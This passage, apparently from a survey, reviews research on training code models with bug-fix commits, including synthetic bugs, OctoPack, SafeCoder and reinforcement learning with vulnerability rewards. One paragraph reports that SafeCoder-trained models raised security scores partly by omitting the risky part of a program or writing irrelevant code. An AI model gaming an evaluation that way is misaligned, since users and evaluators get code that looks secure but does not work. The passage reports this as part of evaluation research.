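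The second model learned to make mistakes that look human, such as calling `get` instead of `pop` or leaving out a `break`. It produced fewer typos and syntax errors than programmers make, because programmers usually correct those before committing. Undoing a fix was also easier to predict than making one (the loss was about a third lower), perhaps because many fixes add code and undoing them only requires deleting it. The artificial bugs gave Drain and colleagues far more training data. Their final repair model fixed 68% of the bugs in their own tests on the first attempt, or 75% if it saw the error messages. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) uses the same reversal to create practice tasks for current models.

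In *OctoPack*, Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained StarCoder on commits, with the message as the instruction and the changed code as the answer. They filtered 4 terabytes of commits down to 2 gigabytes, partly by requiring messages that read like commands, then trained on only 5,000 of them, along with ordinary conversations. About 20% of the commits in the Python part of the filtered data were bug fixes. The trained model, OctoCoder, repaired 27.0% of the bugs in a set of short exercises, compared with 13.4% for StarCoder.

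The commits were especially useful for repair. Other kinds of instruction data improved the model's ability to write new code about as much as commits did, but without commits it was much worse at fixing bugs. Learning to fix bugs doesn't necessarily teach a model to avoid writing them, and OctoCoder still often wrote vulnerable code when other researchers tested its security.

### Security fixes as training pairs

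The best evidence that bug-fix pairs can change what a model writes comes from security. *An Exploratory Study on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Secure Code Generation* used only the repaired side of 4,900 vulnerability-fixing commits, a simple approach that still raised the share of CodeGen2's C code that was secure from 56% to 62.4%. Training on whole functions or blocks worked better than training on whole files, which are mostly unrelated to the fix, or on single lines, which lack context.

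*Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero et al., 2024) uses both the vulnerable and the secure version of each fix. Its method, SafeCoder, trains only on the tokens that differ between them. It raises the probability of the secure tokens with the usual loss, −log P. For the vulnerable tokens, it uses −log(1 − P), which grows as the model becomes more likely to write them. In the shop example, this would make `>=` more likely and `>` less likely at that point in the code.

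Wrong labels do more harm with this method than with filtering. If a good commit is mislabeled as bad, a filter loses one example, whereas SafeCoder would teach the model to avoid correct code. Its developers therefore checked the labels strictly. They used keywords and size limits to narrow 145 million commits down to 150,000. CodeQL could analyze about 25,000 of those, and it confirmed that 1,211 had removed a vulnerability. The developers then balanced the types of weakness, which left 465 pairs, and added about 800 from earlier work.

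The table shows how often two small open models then wrote secure code in 60 test scenarios.

| Training | StarCoder-1B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 62.9% | 69.9% |
| SafeCoder | 92.1% | 90.9% |
| SafeCoder without masks | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| SafeCoder without the penalty for vulnerable code | 87.0% | 79.0% |

Both the masks and the penalty helped, but the improvement barely extended to weaknesses that weren't in the training pairs. On those, SafeCoder lowered StarCoder-1B's score from 61.4% to 57.4% and made almost no difference to Phi-2's. Of the four models tested this way, only Mistral-7B clearly improved. The models seem to have learned particular corrections rather than how to write secure code in general, so this approach would need reliable pairs for every kind of mistake.

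SafeCoder used CodeQL both to choose the new training pairs and to score the results, which may exaggerate the gains. More seriously, the security test didn't check whether the code worked. SafeCoder's models did about as well as the others on HumanEval, but those exercises have little to do with security. When *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) tested security and functionality on the same tasks, SafeCoder and similar methods often broke working code. Some of the apparent gain in security came from leaving out the risky part of the program or writing irrelevant code.

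Later methods try to avoid this. Preference tuning shows the model two answers to the same request and trains it to favor one. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) limits this training to the parts where the secure and insecure versions differ, though its pairs come from another model, not from commits. According to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), the method reduced security issues by 19–40% and slightly improved the code's general quality.

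*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* reports that earlier methods, including preference tuning on vulnerable and fixed pairs, lowered a combined score for security and working code by 14–54%, while its own method raised the score by about 10%. This method also uses past fixes, but to train the vulnerability detector and generate tasks that tend to cause vulnerabilities, so the model being trained never has to imitate the old code. However, the reward for working code is only a proxy, because it checks whether the new answer is similar in length and structure to the original model's answer.

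All of these experiments added a small amount of training after pretraining, and most used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. They don't show what would happen if a developer used commit history to clean trillions of tokens of pretraining data.

### Testing a filter on a real model

Published training recipes use commit history mainly to choose projects. *Seed-Coder* takes its commits from repositories with at least 100 stars, 10 forks, 100 commits and 100 days of maintenance. It also uses a model to score individual files on readability, modularity, clarity and reusability, and drops roughly the lowest-scoring 10%. Neither step checks whether somebody later fixed a bug in the file.

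Neither Jahanshahi and Mockus nor Chopra trained a model to test their proposals. In their review of 114 papers, He and colleagues write that the field still needs research on the origin of training data and experiments that isolate its effects.

The exposure results from Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that replacing buggy files would help only partly, because models that had seen only the fix still wrote the bug more often.

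A direct test would train the same small model from scratch on several versions of one corpus: the original, one with buggy files replaced by their later fixed versions, and one in which the lines that fixes removed are masked from the loss. It would also need a control version that replaces an equal number of files with newer versions that contain no known fix, since an improvement might otherwise come from newer code in general rather than from the repairs. Researchers should use tests to score the models on old bugs, on ordinary code, and on bugs that nobody had found when they built the filter.

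The test would have to be large, because known fixes affect only a few percent of files. Suppose 3% of a model's database queries are vulnerable and the filter lowers this to 2.7%. The researchers would need about 48,000 independent queries from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also have to train several models on each version of the corpus, because two training runs on identical data can differ by that much.
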